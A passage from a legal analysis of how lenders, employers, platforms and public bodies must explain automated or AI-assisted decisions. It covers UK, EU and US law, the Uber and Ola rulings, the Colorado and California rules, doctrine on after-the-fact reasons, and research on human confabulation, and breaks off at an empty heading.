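The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. An organisation may now make significant decisions by purely automated means in most circumstances if it provides safeguards. Stricter limits now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

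Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it. When judging this, the organisation must consider how far profiling determined the result. A loan officer who approves every recommendation without reading the file would probably not be meaningfully involved.

Article 22C requires the organisation to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK version of Article 15(1)(h) still gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. UK courts may take into account CJEU judgments handed down since the end of 2020, including SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet, but don't have to follow them. A British lender could therefore argue that its duty falls short of explaining what it "actually applied". However, the CJEU reasoned that people can't contest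 a decision they don't understand, and that reasoning applies equally to the British text.

The Consumer Credit Directive doesn't apply in the UK, and British credit law contains no general duty to give reasons for a refusal. A lender that refuses credit because of information from a credit reference agency must say so and identify the agency. If the hypothetical applicant lived in Leeds and an officer had genuinely considered the application, the lender might not have to give any reasons.

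*Explaining decisions made with AI*, the regulator's most detailed advice, recommends more than the statute requires. The Information Commissioner's Office published it with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. It distinguishes six kinds of explanation, including the reasons for a decision, the data behind it and the people responsible for it. It advises organisations to use black-box models only if they have thoroughly considered the risks and have additional tools that make the results interpretable enough for the setting. A tested post-hoc explanation could therefore satisfy this guidance. However, the advice predates the 2025 Act, and the regulator has said that it will revise its guidance to reflect the new law.

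## Employment: reasons owed to applicants, employees and platform workers

Lenders in the United States and the European Union must give consumers some explanation for a refusal, but employers' duties vary much more. EU rules entitle couriers to written reasons by the day an app suspends their account, while most US employers can reject an applicant without giving any reason. Unlike a credit refusal, which rests on a prediction about repayment, a dismissal often rests on an accusation such as fraud, which workers can't answer unless they know what they supposedly did.

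### The Uber and Ola judgments

The leading European cases concern drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, most of whom worked in the UK. The drivers relied on the GDPR's right to information about automated decisions, but in 2021 a district court in Amsterdam refused most of their requests. A key question was whether the companies' algorithms had legal or similarly significant effects on the drivers (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a broader view in three judgments on 4 April 2023.

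The first judgment concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary, Uber had told the drivers, without any personal contact, that they had breached its terms by committing fraud. Uber argued that the decisions weren't automated because its employees had reviewed each case. The court found that Uber hadn't shown the review to be much more than symbolic. For example, Uber hadn't explained what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had.

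In the second case, Uber drivers asked how the company matched them with passengers, set fares in advance and calculated their average ratings, WageIndicator reports. Uber had described these systems only in general terms. In the third case, against Ola, drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how the company allocated journeys, according to WageIndicator. They knew that the score and the profile existed, but not how Ola used them.

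The Amsterdam court ordered Uber and Ola to explain the logic of these systems. IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court’s Uber & Ola rulings*, from the University of Amsterdam's information law institute, lists matching, fraud detection and dynamic pricing among the systems covered. The companies had to disclose the main factors and the weight of each, so that drivers could understand the decisions and check whether their data had been processed correctly, but did not have to hand over their algorithms. The court also rejected the argument that disclosure would undermine security and expose trade secrets, as Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* notes.

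Uber did not comply fully. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties in a case about two dismissed drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

If a model with latent reasoning had flagged these drivers, Uber could have estimated the factors by running the model again with altered trip records. But a driver accused of fraud needs to know which trips were suspicious more than how much each factor counted. Górski's argument that people are owed a justification is stronger here than in the loan case, because fraud either happened or didn't. If the trip records prove it, how the model flagged the driver matters less to whether the dismissal was fair. The GDPR would still require an account of the automated procedure, so Uber would owe the driver both that account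 and a justification.

### Written reasons for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive avoids much of the argument about whether a person or a machine made the decision. Article 11 covers decisions that an automated system supports as well as those it takes, and it protects self-employed people as well as employees. It sets out several stages:

1. The worker can obtain an oral or written explanation of the decision in plain language.
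2. The platform provides a contact person who has the training and authority to discuss the facts, circumstances and reasons behind it.
3. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform gives written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.
4. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise and substantiated written reply.
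5. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform corrects it or pays compensation. It must also change the system, or stop using it, if that is necessary to prevent a repeat.

The third stage makes it risky to wait for a complaint before preparing an explanation. Under the GDPR, a company usually starts preparing one when it receives a request. A platform that suspends a courier at noon must have its reasons ready by then. It could still use a post-hoc explanation, but it would have to generate and check one as part of every suspension.

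Article 10 of the directive also requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. The written reasons should therefore be that person's reasons. Suppose a model flags a courier, and an employee checks the delivery records and finds five orders that the courier marked as delivered but never delivered. The employee can cite those five orders, even if nobody knows how the model spotted them. An employee who approves every flag without checking the records has no such reasons to give, and the platform has arguably also broken Article 10.

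Platforms can still automate decisions about pay and work allocation, where latent reasoning causes more difficulty. Article 9 requires them to tell workers the main parameters of their systems and how important each one is. A language model may give the same fact more weight in one case than in another, so the platform might be able to report only averages, which would do little to explain why a courier's offers were poor on a particular day.

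Most EU countries have not yet put these rights into national law. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. On 1 December they found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the required laws, and that about half of the other countries were debating theirs. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that only four countries met the 2 December deadline. The fourth is apparently Lithuania, which Haász (2026) groups with the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

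Germany was among the countries furthest behind. According to *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026), its upper house was still calling on the government to present a draft bill a month before the deadline. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

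A directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies. A courier in Berlin therefore can't enforce Article 11 directly against a platform, although German courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Until national laws implement the directive, such claims rest mainly on the GDPR, so it still matters whether the decision was automated.

### Other applicants and employees in Europe

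The directive doesn't help someone who applies for an ordinary office job. Some countries require employers to justify dismissals, but EU law contains no general duty to tell unsuccessful applicants why they failed. In *Meister* (2012), a German company twice rejected a software developer without an interview, and she asked whether it had hired someone else. The CJEU held that she had no right to know, but that an employer's refusal to disclose anything can be one of the facts from which a court presumes discrimination.

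Article 86 of the AI Act could matter more in hiring than in consumer credit, where the Consumer Credit Directive largely displaces it. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that filter job applications, evaluate candidates or help decide on promotion and dismissal. Once the article applies, a rejected applicant can rely on it even if a recruiter made the final choice.

### When American employers need a reason

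No general federal law in the United States requires an employer to tell applicants why it rejected them. Most employers can also dismiss staff without giving a reason. A few states, however, give dismissed employees a right to know the reason. In Minnesota, for example, an employee has 15 working days after a dismissal to ask for the reason, and the employer must provide the "truthful reason" in writing within ten working days of the request.

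An employer usually needs a reason only when someone sues for discrimination. If the claim is that the employer treated the applicant worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex, and there is no direct evidence, courts generally follow three steps:

1. The applicant shows that they were qualified and that the circumstances of the rejection suggest discrimination.
2. The employer gives a legitimate reason.
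3. The applicant tries to prove that this reason is a pretext, meaning a cover for discrimination.

The Supreme Court explained the second step in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981). The employer's reason must be "clear and reasonably specific", and the employer must support it with admissible evidence, so that the applicant has a fair chance to attack it. But the employer doesn't have to persuade the court that this reason actually motivated its decision. The burden of proving discrimination stays with the applicant.

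The Supreme Court held in *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993) that a jury may infer discrimination if an employer's stated reason is false, but need not do so. Changing the reason can also count against an employer. In *EEOC v. Sears Roebuck* (2001), a federal appeals court treated the company's shifting justifications as evidence of pretext in themselves.

Some courts, however, distinguish between a false reason and a dishonest one. In *Kulumani v. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association* (2000), another appeals court described pretext as a lie rather than an error. An employer that sincerely believed a wrong post-hoc explanation from its software vendor might therefore escape a finding of pretext. A lender that refused credit and gave the same kind of explanation could still break the law, because Regulation B requires its reasons to be accurate as well as honest.

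An applicant can also argue disparate impact, which doesn't depend on the employer's motives. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the applicant normally has to identify the particular practice that disadvantages a group, but can challenge the whole decision process if its elements can't be separated for analysis. Latent reasoning could easily meet that condition. The employer would then have to show that the ranking as a whole is job-related and necessary for its business, which calls for validating it against job performance rather than giving a reason about one person. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, stopped pursuing disparate impact cases in 2025, but individuals can still sue.

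### What an employer could truthfully say about a ranking

Suppose 200 people apply to be a warehouse supervisor. A model with latent reasoning ranks their CVs, and the recruiter interviews the top ten. A woman ranked 63rd, whose CV shows a two-year employment gap, sues for sex discrimination. The employer has several possible answers.

If an AI model ranks an applicant 63rd, the employer can truthfully say that it interviewed only the top ten. This explains why nobody called her but not why the model ranked her so low. Employers have long relied on test scores as reasons, but with an ordinary test they can show the questions and how they marked the answers. A score with no known basis is more like an interviewer's impression. In *Chapman v. AI Transport* (2000), which involved a haulage company and not artificial intelligence, an appeals court held that an employer may rely on a subjective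 reason only if it gives a clear and specific factual basis for it. Saying that it disliked an applicant's appearance might not be enough, but citing uncombed hair and dandruff would be. By analogy, "the model ranked her low" may be too vague.

The employer might point out afterwards that all ten interviewees had more supervisory experience. That may be true, but it may not be why the model ranked them higher. If the applicant's expert adds five years of supervisory experience to her CV and her rank barely changes, the result contradicts the reason the employer gave the court.

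The employer could test the model by removing the applicant's employment gap and running the ranking again, and might find that she rises to 8th. This is probably the most accurate answer available, but also the riskiest for the employer. Women are more likely than men to have gaps for childcare, so the result may support a disparate impact claim. Employers therefore have a reason not to run the test, at least until a court orders them to or their lawyers can keep the results confidential.

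If the recruiter read the applicant's CV before the rejection and found that she lacked a forklift licence the job required, the employer can give that as the recruiter's own reason. It can't honestly do so if the recruiter never got as far as her CV, which was the 63rd.

A ranking is also harder to explain than a loan refusal because it depends on the other applicants. The same CV might rank 5th in a weaker group. A rerun therefore needs all 200 CVs. If the model compared the CVs with each other, the order in which it read them may have mattered too. Federal rules generally require private employers to keep hiring records for one year, or until a discrimination case ends, but they were not written with copies of a vendor's model in mind.

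### Background reports and undisclosed scores

The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives applicants some rights when an employer buys information about them. The employer must tell the applicant in writing that it may obtain a consumer report and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must provide a copy and a summary of the person's rights. The Act doesn't require the employer to give reasons for the rejection, but afterward the employer must send the same basic notice as a lender, which includes a statement that the agency didn't make the decision and can't give the reasons for it.

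Receiving a copy of the report before a rejection is still valuable. A worker who finds someone else's conviction in it can correct the error before losing the job, without knowing how a model would have used the information. Lenders have no equivalent duty to send loan applicants a copy of their credit file before refusing a loan.

Whether these rights cover AI scores is disputed. In October 2024 the CFPB said in Circular 2024-06 that they can cover background dossiers and algorithmic scores that vendors sell to employers. The agency withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with other guidance. The statute hasn't changed, so coverage depends on whether a vendor assembles or evaluates information about people in order to supply reports to others. An employer that runs a model on its own computers to assess the CVs it receives would normally fall outside the statute.

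A lawsuit filed in January 2026 could test the CFPB's withdrawn interpretation. Two job seekers sued the hiring software company Eightfold in California, alleging that it scores applicants from zero to five on their likelihood of success without letting them see or dispute the result. Eightfold has said it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide. If the plaintiffs win, applicants might receive their scores and the information behind them, but those scores could still come from latent reasoning that nobody has explained.

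*Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known case against a vendor, is a discrimination case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleged that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that employers rejected him every time. One rejection reportedly came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 a federal court in California ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. In May 2025 it allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. The claim depends on a pattern across many applicants, so the plaintiffs may be able to prove it without learning why any one employer rejected Mobley.

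Explanations can become evidence in employment disputes. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman whom the software company Intuit had turned down for promotion after a video interview on HireVue's platform. The feedback advised her to practise "active listening". HireVue responded that Intuit hadn't used an AI assessment in that interview. A vague rejection would have given her less to challenge, whether a person or software produced the advice.

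### Notices and audits in New York City and Illinois

Some American laws regulate hiring software without requiring employers to explain individual results. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools every year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates, at least ten business days before using a tool, that it will be used and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess.

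The audit compares selection rates. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.8. An auditor can calculate this ratio as easily for a model with latent reasoning as for a scorecard, because the ratio depends only on the results. But the law sets no minimum ratio, and the warehouse applicant can't learn anything about her own rank from the audit.

Compliance seems to be poor. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. It couldn't determine how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer can decide that its tool doesn't influence hiring enough for the law to apply. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

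Illinois law also focuses on notice. Since January 2026, employers there have had to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. The state prohibits uses of AI that have discriminatory effects, but a rejected applicant has no general right to an explanation.

### Colorado's new law

Colorado will require more. On 14 May 2026 its governor signed SB 26-189 to replace an earlier AI law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 in fields that include employment, lending, housing and insurance. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an organisation has duties if the output of an automated system is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. It must notify people before using the system, although a prominent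 public notice is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it must provide:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the role the system played
- a simple way to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data used
- an explanation of the person's rights to correct data and to ask for human review

None of these items is a reason for the decision. An employer could describe the system's role by writing that a tool ranked the applications and the recruiter interviewed the top ten. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to show customers all the data behind an AI refusal. That goes somewhat beyond this list, which covers the types and sources of data, though customers can also request the data itself under the state's privacy law.

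The Colorado Department of Law's first draft of the rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, would have added the missing requirement to give the principal reasons for the outcome. "Internal standards" would have been too vague, but "credit score and length of employment" would have been specific enough. If a principal reason was a score, the organisation would have had to disclose the score and the data behind it.

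The draft was stricter still about inferences. In its example, an employer that rejects someone because of their apparent socioeconomic status, inferred from their employment history and location, would have to identify both the inference and the data. By contrast, the CFPB's withdrawn circular on credit refusals suggested that a lender should cite the underlying fact. With latent reasoning, an employer may be able to establish that location affected the result but not whether the model treated it as a sign of class, commuting time or something else. Of all the American proposals, the draft comes closest to requiring an employer to put a model's internal states into words.

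The law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) concluded that a tool would be unusable for employment decisions in Colorado if its vendor couldn't produce the principal reasons for an individual result. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that a revised draft in October still went beyond the statute in several places. A requirement to give reasons might be open to the same objection. The statute tells the attorney general to clarify what organisations must disclose, but its examples of possible rules mention data and the system's role, not reasons. However, it also refers to "meaningful and understandable information about consequential decisions", which supports a wider reading.

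The attorney general adopted rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) describes a presumption that a rank or score influenced the decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding. In the rules' example, a hiring manager interviews every candidate, reviews their work and also sees an AI score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that independent review, whereas a manager who simply hires the top name on the list can't. Relevant evidence includes how much time the manager had and whether the employer made a decision that differed from the system's output.

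The person can then ask for human review, which the organisation must offer where commercially reasonable. According to Staney, the organisation must complete the review within 45 days and without AI assistance. The statute requires the reviewer to consider the primary evidence and to have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output. An employer therefore needs some account of those factors for its reviewer, regardless of what the letter to the applicant must contain. Ogletree Deakins explains that, under the proposed rules, the reviewer should if feasible be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. PYMNTS reports that the adopted rules specify when a company may decline a request.

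People can't sue under the new law because only the attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving the organisation 60 days to correct the problem. Enforcement is also on hold because of a challenge by the AI company xAI. Staney reports that a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

### California's regulations and the position for credit

California's privacy agency has issued regulations on automated decisions that also apply from 1 January 2027, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the thresholds as "vastly different". California's regulations cover only systems that replace or substantially replace human decisions. A business falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The hiring manager in Colorado's example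 would probably take the employer outside California's regulations. In Colorado, the same employer starts out covered and has to produce evidence.

Where California's regulations apply, they require more detail than Colorado's statute. A person can request enough information about the system's logic to understand how it processed their personal information to produce an output about them. The business must also explain how it used the output in the decision. Trade secrets are exempt. This wording is closer to the GDPR's than to Regulation B's. A list of influential facts from a CV might satisfy it, since under the regulations the answer may include the parameters behind an output. However, such a list arguably shows what the system processed without explaining how.

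The two states also differ on couriers and drivers. California's regulations cover opportunities for independent contractors. Colorado's statute covers work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so a platform that treats its couriers as self-employed could argue that the statute does not cover them.

Colorado's law will probably matter more than California's for credit. California's regulations cover lending decisions, but the privacy act behind them exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already governs, which includes most of what a bank collects from a loan applicant. Colorado's act applies to various kinds of data that California's rules exempt (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026).

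If the hypothetical loan applicant lived in Denver, the lender could use its federal refusal letter to meet Colorado's requirements only if the letter stated, besides the principal reasons, that a model influenced the decision, what role it played and how the applicant could obtain more information or a human review. If the model had only read the payslips and calculated the 47% ratio for a scorecard, the lender could argue that this use was exempt, because the act excludes narrow data-processing tasks that neither generate an inference about the person nor materially influence the decision. If the model had got the ratio wrong, the applicant would reply that it did materially influence the decision.

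## How courts treat reasons written after a decision

Most of the laws described so far let a lender or employer write its explanation after it has decided, but public bodies have less freedom to do this. When someone challenges an official decision in court, judges usually assess it on the reasons the officials gave at the time and distrust later ones. These rules don't directly govern private lenders or employers, but courts have spent decades working out when a late explanation is acceptable, and much of the suspicion of post-hoc explanations resembles the courts' distrust of late reasons.

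### The American rule

The rule comes from the US Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). A utility company's managers had bought preferred shares in the company while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise it. The SEC found no fraud, but approved the reorganisation only on condition that the managers gave up those shares at cost plus 4% interest, while other holders of preferred shares received stock in the new company. The SEC based this condition on earlier court decisions about people in positions of trust, but the Supreme Court found that those decisions didn't support it.

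By then the SEC had a better argument. It told the Court that its long experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule, because managers control the timing of the process. The Court accepted that the SEC had broad powers to protect investors, but said the order had to be "measured by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done". It therefore refused to uphold the order on a ground the SEC hadn't relied on when it made the order.

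Appeal courts are more generous to lower courts than to agencies, and will uphold a correct result that a judge reached for the wrong reason. The Court explained that they can do this when they have the power to decide the point themselves. Congress had given the SEC the job of judging whether reorganisations were fair, so a court that supplied the missing policy reason would have been making the SEC's decision for it. The rule therefore protects the division of authority as well as the honesty of the explanation.

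Justice Black, dissenting, thought the SEC's grounds were clear enough and complained that the Court was only making the agency "use more words". Later events partly support his complaint. The SEC reconsidered, changed its rationale and reached the same result. In 1947 the Court upheld the new order in an opinion by Justice Murphy, who had joined Black's dissent.

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the US Supreme Court applied the rule to DACA, a programme that shields people brought to the United States as children from deportation. Acting secretary Elaine Duke had ended the programme in September 2017, giving one reason, that it was illegal. After a lower court found her explanation inadequate, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memorandum giving three reasons: the programme was illegal, it was at least legally doubtful, and there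 were policy grounds for ending it. The Court refused to consider the second and third reasons because Duke had not given them.

The Court said an agency in this position can either explain more fully the reasons it had at the time or make a new decision on any lawful grounds, following the required procedure again. Nielsen had chosen to explain the old decision, so she was limited to Duke's reasons. The government called a new decision an idle formality. The Court answered that the rule against new reasons lets the public respond in time, gives people confidence that a reason isn't just a convenient position for a lawsuit, and spares them from having to respond to reasons that keep changing. Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the rule restricts only what lawyers may argue. The majority replied that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker", so the rule also applies to agency officials.

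Suppose the applicant had sought a disaster loan from the Small Business Administration, a federal agency that lends directly, and the agency's refusal letter had cited only the 47% debt ratio. In court, the agency could explain how it calculated the ratio and why it considered 47% too high. It couldn't add the four recent enquiries as a reason, but it could reconsider the application and cite them in a new refusal.

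### England and the European Union

In *Ermakov*, a 1995 case, a man who had moved from Greece applied to Westminster City Council for housing as a homeless person. The council wrote to Greece to check his account, received no reply and refused him. After he went to court, an official swore that the council had really refused him because he had accommodation available in Greece. The Court of Appeal did not let the council rely on this new reason. It held that late evidence should generally be "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction", as quoted in the case summary *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov*. A council may correct a transcription error, restore a missing word or clarify an obscure phrase.

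In *Ermakov*, the court rejected the late reason even though it was supposedly the true one. Judges can rarely tell whether an official's revised reason is the real one or an invention, and the applicant had prepared his case against the reason in the letter. Under the later case *Nash v Chelsea College of Art* (2001), an English court should consider whether the new reasons are consistent with the old ones, whether they were the original reasons, whether there is a risk that someone composed them to defend the decision, how much time has passed, and whether litigation had already begun.

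English judges have more freedom to expand their own reasons. Under *Paulin v Paulin*, which the New Law Journal's *Civil litigation* (2009) summarises, a judge may do so at any time until the court seals the order, and a party who finds the reasons inadequate should generally ask for more before appealing. Górski compares lenders to judges, who often settle on a result before writing the justification, and this rule gives the comparison some legal support. But the judge must finish the justification before the order becomes final, or soon after if an appeal court asks for it.

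Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) requires legal acts to "state the reasons on which they are based". Under Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, the right to good administration includes the administration's obligation to give reasons for its decisions. Both provisions apply to the EU's own institutions and bodies. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* explains that the duty to give reasons exists so that people can challenge decisions and courts can review them.

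That purpose determines when the reasons are due. In *Michel v Parliament* (1981), a dispute over a staff competition, the CJEU held that an institution must in principle send its reasons together with the decision. Learning the reasons during the court case doesn't make up for their absence, because by then the person has already had to decide whether to sue. The CJEU repeated this in *Elf Aquitaine v Commission* (2011), when it annulled a €45 million cartel fine because the European Commission hadn't adequately explained why it rejected the company's defence.

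EU courts let an institution clarify reasons that were originally brief. In recruitment competitions with many candidates, they have also allowed selection boards to send short reasons first and individual explanations on request. An institution can't replace its original reasons with entirely new ones. If it used a model with latent reasoning to reject a candidate, it would have to establish its main reasons before it sent the rejection, and it could add detail from later tests of the model. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* considers the duty to give reasons a useful starting point for institutions that rely on AI but finds it unclear on several points.

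### A timely reason that was not the real one

Officials can also give a false reason at the time of a decision. Commerce secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 US census and said that the Department of Justice needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court accepted that the evidence could support the decision, but it sent the matter back because it didn't believe the explanation.

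The Court relied on the order of events. According to Justia's summary, Ross took steps to reinstate the question a week into his tenure, without any concern for voting rights, and his staff tried to get other agencies to ask for the data before they turned to the voting rights rationale. Chief Justice Roberts wrote, in a passage quoted by the Sun Journal, that accepting contrived reasons "would defeat the purpose of the enterprise". Agencies have to give genuine reasons so that courts and the public can scrutinise them.

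This outcome was unusual. American courts ordinarily don't look behind a stated reason without strong evidence of bad faith, and they allow officials to have other motives too. Even so, the case is a problem for the view that a sound justification is always enough, because enforcing the Voting Rights Act was a respectable reason to collect the data but wasn't why Ross wanted it.

### Whether the analogy holds for models

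Computer scientists call an explanation post-hoc if it is produced after the model's output, whereas courts object to reasons that appear after the authority has taken its decision. If the Small Business Administration ran an attribution tool a second after the model scored an application, and an official checked the result and put it in the refusal letter, a court would treat the explanation as on time. *Chenery* therefore doesn't rule out latent reasoning, but it gives an agency a strong incentive to prepare its explanation before it announces the decision.

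An explanation prepared in time might still be wrong about the model. *Commerce* is only a partial guide because Ross's department knew where its rationale had come from, whereas an agency using a model may sincerely believe a mistaken attribution. The case doesn't settle whether a court would accept that attribution as the reason the official adopted or find that the agency never understood its own decision.

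How a court treats a late explanation depends on whether it elaborates the original reason or gives a new one, and the factors in *Nash* are a reasonable way to test this. Suppose the agency's letter cited the debt ratio, and the agency later reruns the same version of the model and finds that the application succeeds with a ratio of 42%. That looks like elaboration, because it is new evidence for the reason already given. If the agency instead asks another language model to write a persuasive paragraph about debt, the paragraph may be consistent with the letter, but nothing connects it with the original computation, and there is an obvious risk that it was written to defend the decision.

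A rerun can also contradict the letter, for example by showing that the enquiries led to the refusal and the ratio made no difference. On the approach in *Ermakov*, a public body couldn't then defend its decision by substituting the true reason. For a private lender, the finding would suggest that the original letter broke Regulation B's rule on accuracy. Either organisation would be safer if it tested the explanation before sending the letter. Once the letter has been sent, the risk of finding a contradiction gives the organisation a reason not to test.

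The analogy is weakest where the law requires disclosure. *Chenery* and *Ermakov* stop a public body from using late reasons to defend a decision. An applicant who asks for an explanation under the GDPR wants to find out what happened, and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment requires the lender to explain what it actually applied. An accurate explanation meets that need even if it is late and contradicts the refusal letter, so it would make little sense for a court to exclude it because of its date. US employment law is also less strict about timing, since *Burdine* lets an employer state its reason for the first time in court, though changing the reason can count as evidence of pretext.

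The public-law cases don't support a general ban on reconstructed explanations, but the courts' suspicion of explanations that nobody can connect with the original decision carries over to AI. Officials may have notes and emails from the time to show that connection. A lender can use a stored chain of thought in the same way, if the text is reliable. When the reasoning is latent, the best substitute is to keep the exact model and its inputs so that someone can test the explanation later.

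### People reconstruct their reasons too

Defenders of opaque models reply that no one asks this much of human beings. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics hold machines to a double standard. People accept an official's explanation in terms of aims and considerations, and the paper argues that the same kind of explanation should normally be enough for an AI system.

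Psychological research gives the reply some support. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reported an experiment in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly.

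In another study, students memorised pairs of words and then answered seemingly unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across several cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students seldom mentioned the word pairs and said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by drawing on common assumptions about what usually causes it. Nisbett and Bellows (1977) found a similar pattern in a simulated hiring decision. They varied details in a job applicant's file, such as her looks, her grades and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. Participants were poor at reporting which details had influenced their judgments, except when they judged her intelligence. Their reports resembled the guesses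 of people who had never seen the file.

*Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) offers a less damaging interpretation of the stockings experiment. Shoppers may inspect the row from left to right and favour the latest pair unless it seems worse. Position would then affect the result only through the order of inspection, and people could truthfully deny choosing a pair because of where it lay.

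Experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that their choice has been switched, are harder to explain away. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants detected only about a quarter of the swaps. Some justified their "choice" with a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

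Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) extended the method to moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They gave 160 people a survey and secretly reversed the meaning of two statements after the participants had rated them. When asked to discuss their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of their original ratings. Judges and loan officers do something close to this when they defend a decision from a file.

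These experiments show that a fluent and sincere explanation can be false. But they used trivial choices, hidden influences or deliberate deception, so they don't show that an officer who refuses a loan over a 47% ratio is usually mistaken about why. Slosser and Olsen regard people's tendency to fit explanations to decisions they have already made as a major reason why the law requires decisions to be reviewable. On that view, the research supports distrusting reasons that anyone gives after a decision, and it is a poor argument for trusting a machine's.

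### Cross-examination and reruns

The usual answer to the double-standard argument, and part of Sarid and Ben-Zvi's case, is that people can be questioned. A lawyer can ask a loan officer when the debt ratio first came up, whether other applicants with similar ratios got loans, and what the officer wrote to colleagues that day. Officers who lie under oath risk punishment. Someone who gives a reason also commits to applying it consistently. A warehouse recruiter who rejects one applicant for lacking a forklift licence will have trouble explaining why they hired another applicant without one.

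American administrative law limits the advantage of being able to question a human official about a decision. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Morgan* (1941) that courts should not probe officials' mental processes, and in 2018 it blocked lawyers from questioning Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross under oath in litigation over the census citizenship question. The evidence against his explanation for adding the question came mostly from documents and other officials. Choice blindness, in which people give reasons for choices they did not make, suggests a further limit, because questioning is better at exposing liars than people who believe their own reconstructed reasons.

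Lawyers can't cross-examine a model the way they can a witness. If a lender asked a language model why it refused the loan, the answer would be new text from a new computation, and the model would face no penalty if the answer was false. But if the lender has kept the exact version and settings, an investigator can present the same application a thousand times with one fact changed, which no lawyer can do with a witness. Nisbett and Wilson could detect the effect of the stockings' position only by comparing many shoppers, because they couldn't have one shopper choose again with no memory of the first choice.

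A court can also hold the lender to the reasons it gives, even if it can't hold the model to them. If the lender tells one applicant that 47% was too high and the same model approves similar people at 52%, a court can ask the lender to explain the difference. Treating people and machines alike would mean testing both kinds of explanation against whatever evidence is available. A lender that keeps its model secret, or lets the provider delete it, gives up the model's main advantage over a human witness, which is that it can be rerun and tested.

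### Rulings on reasons written by AI

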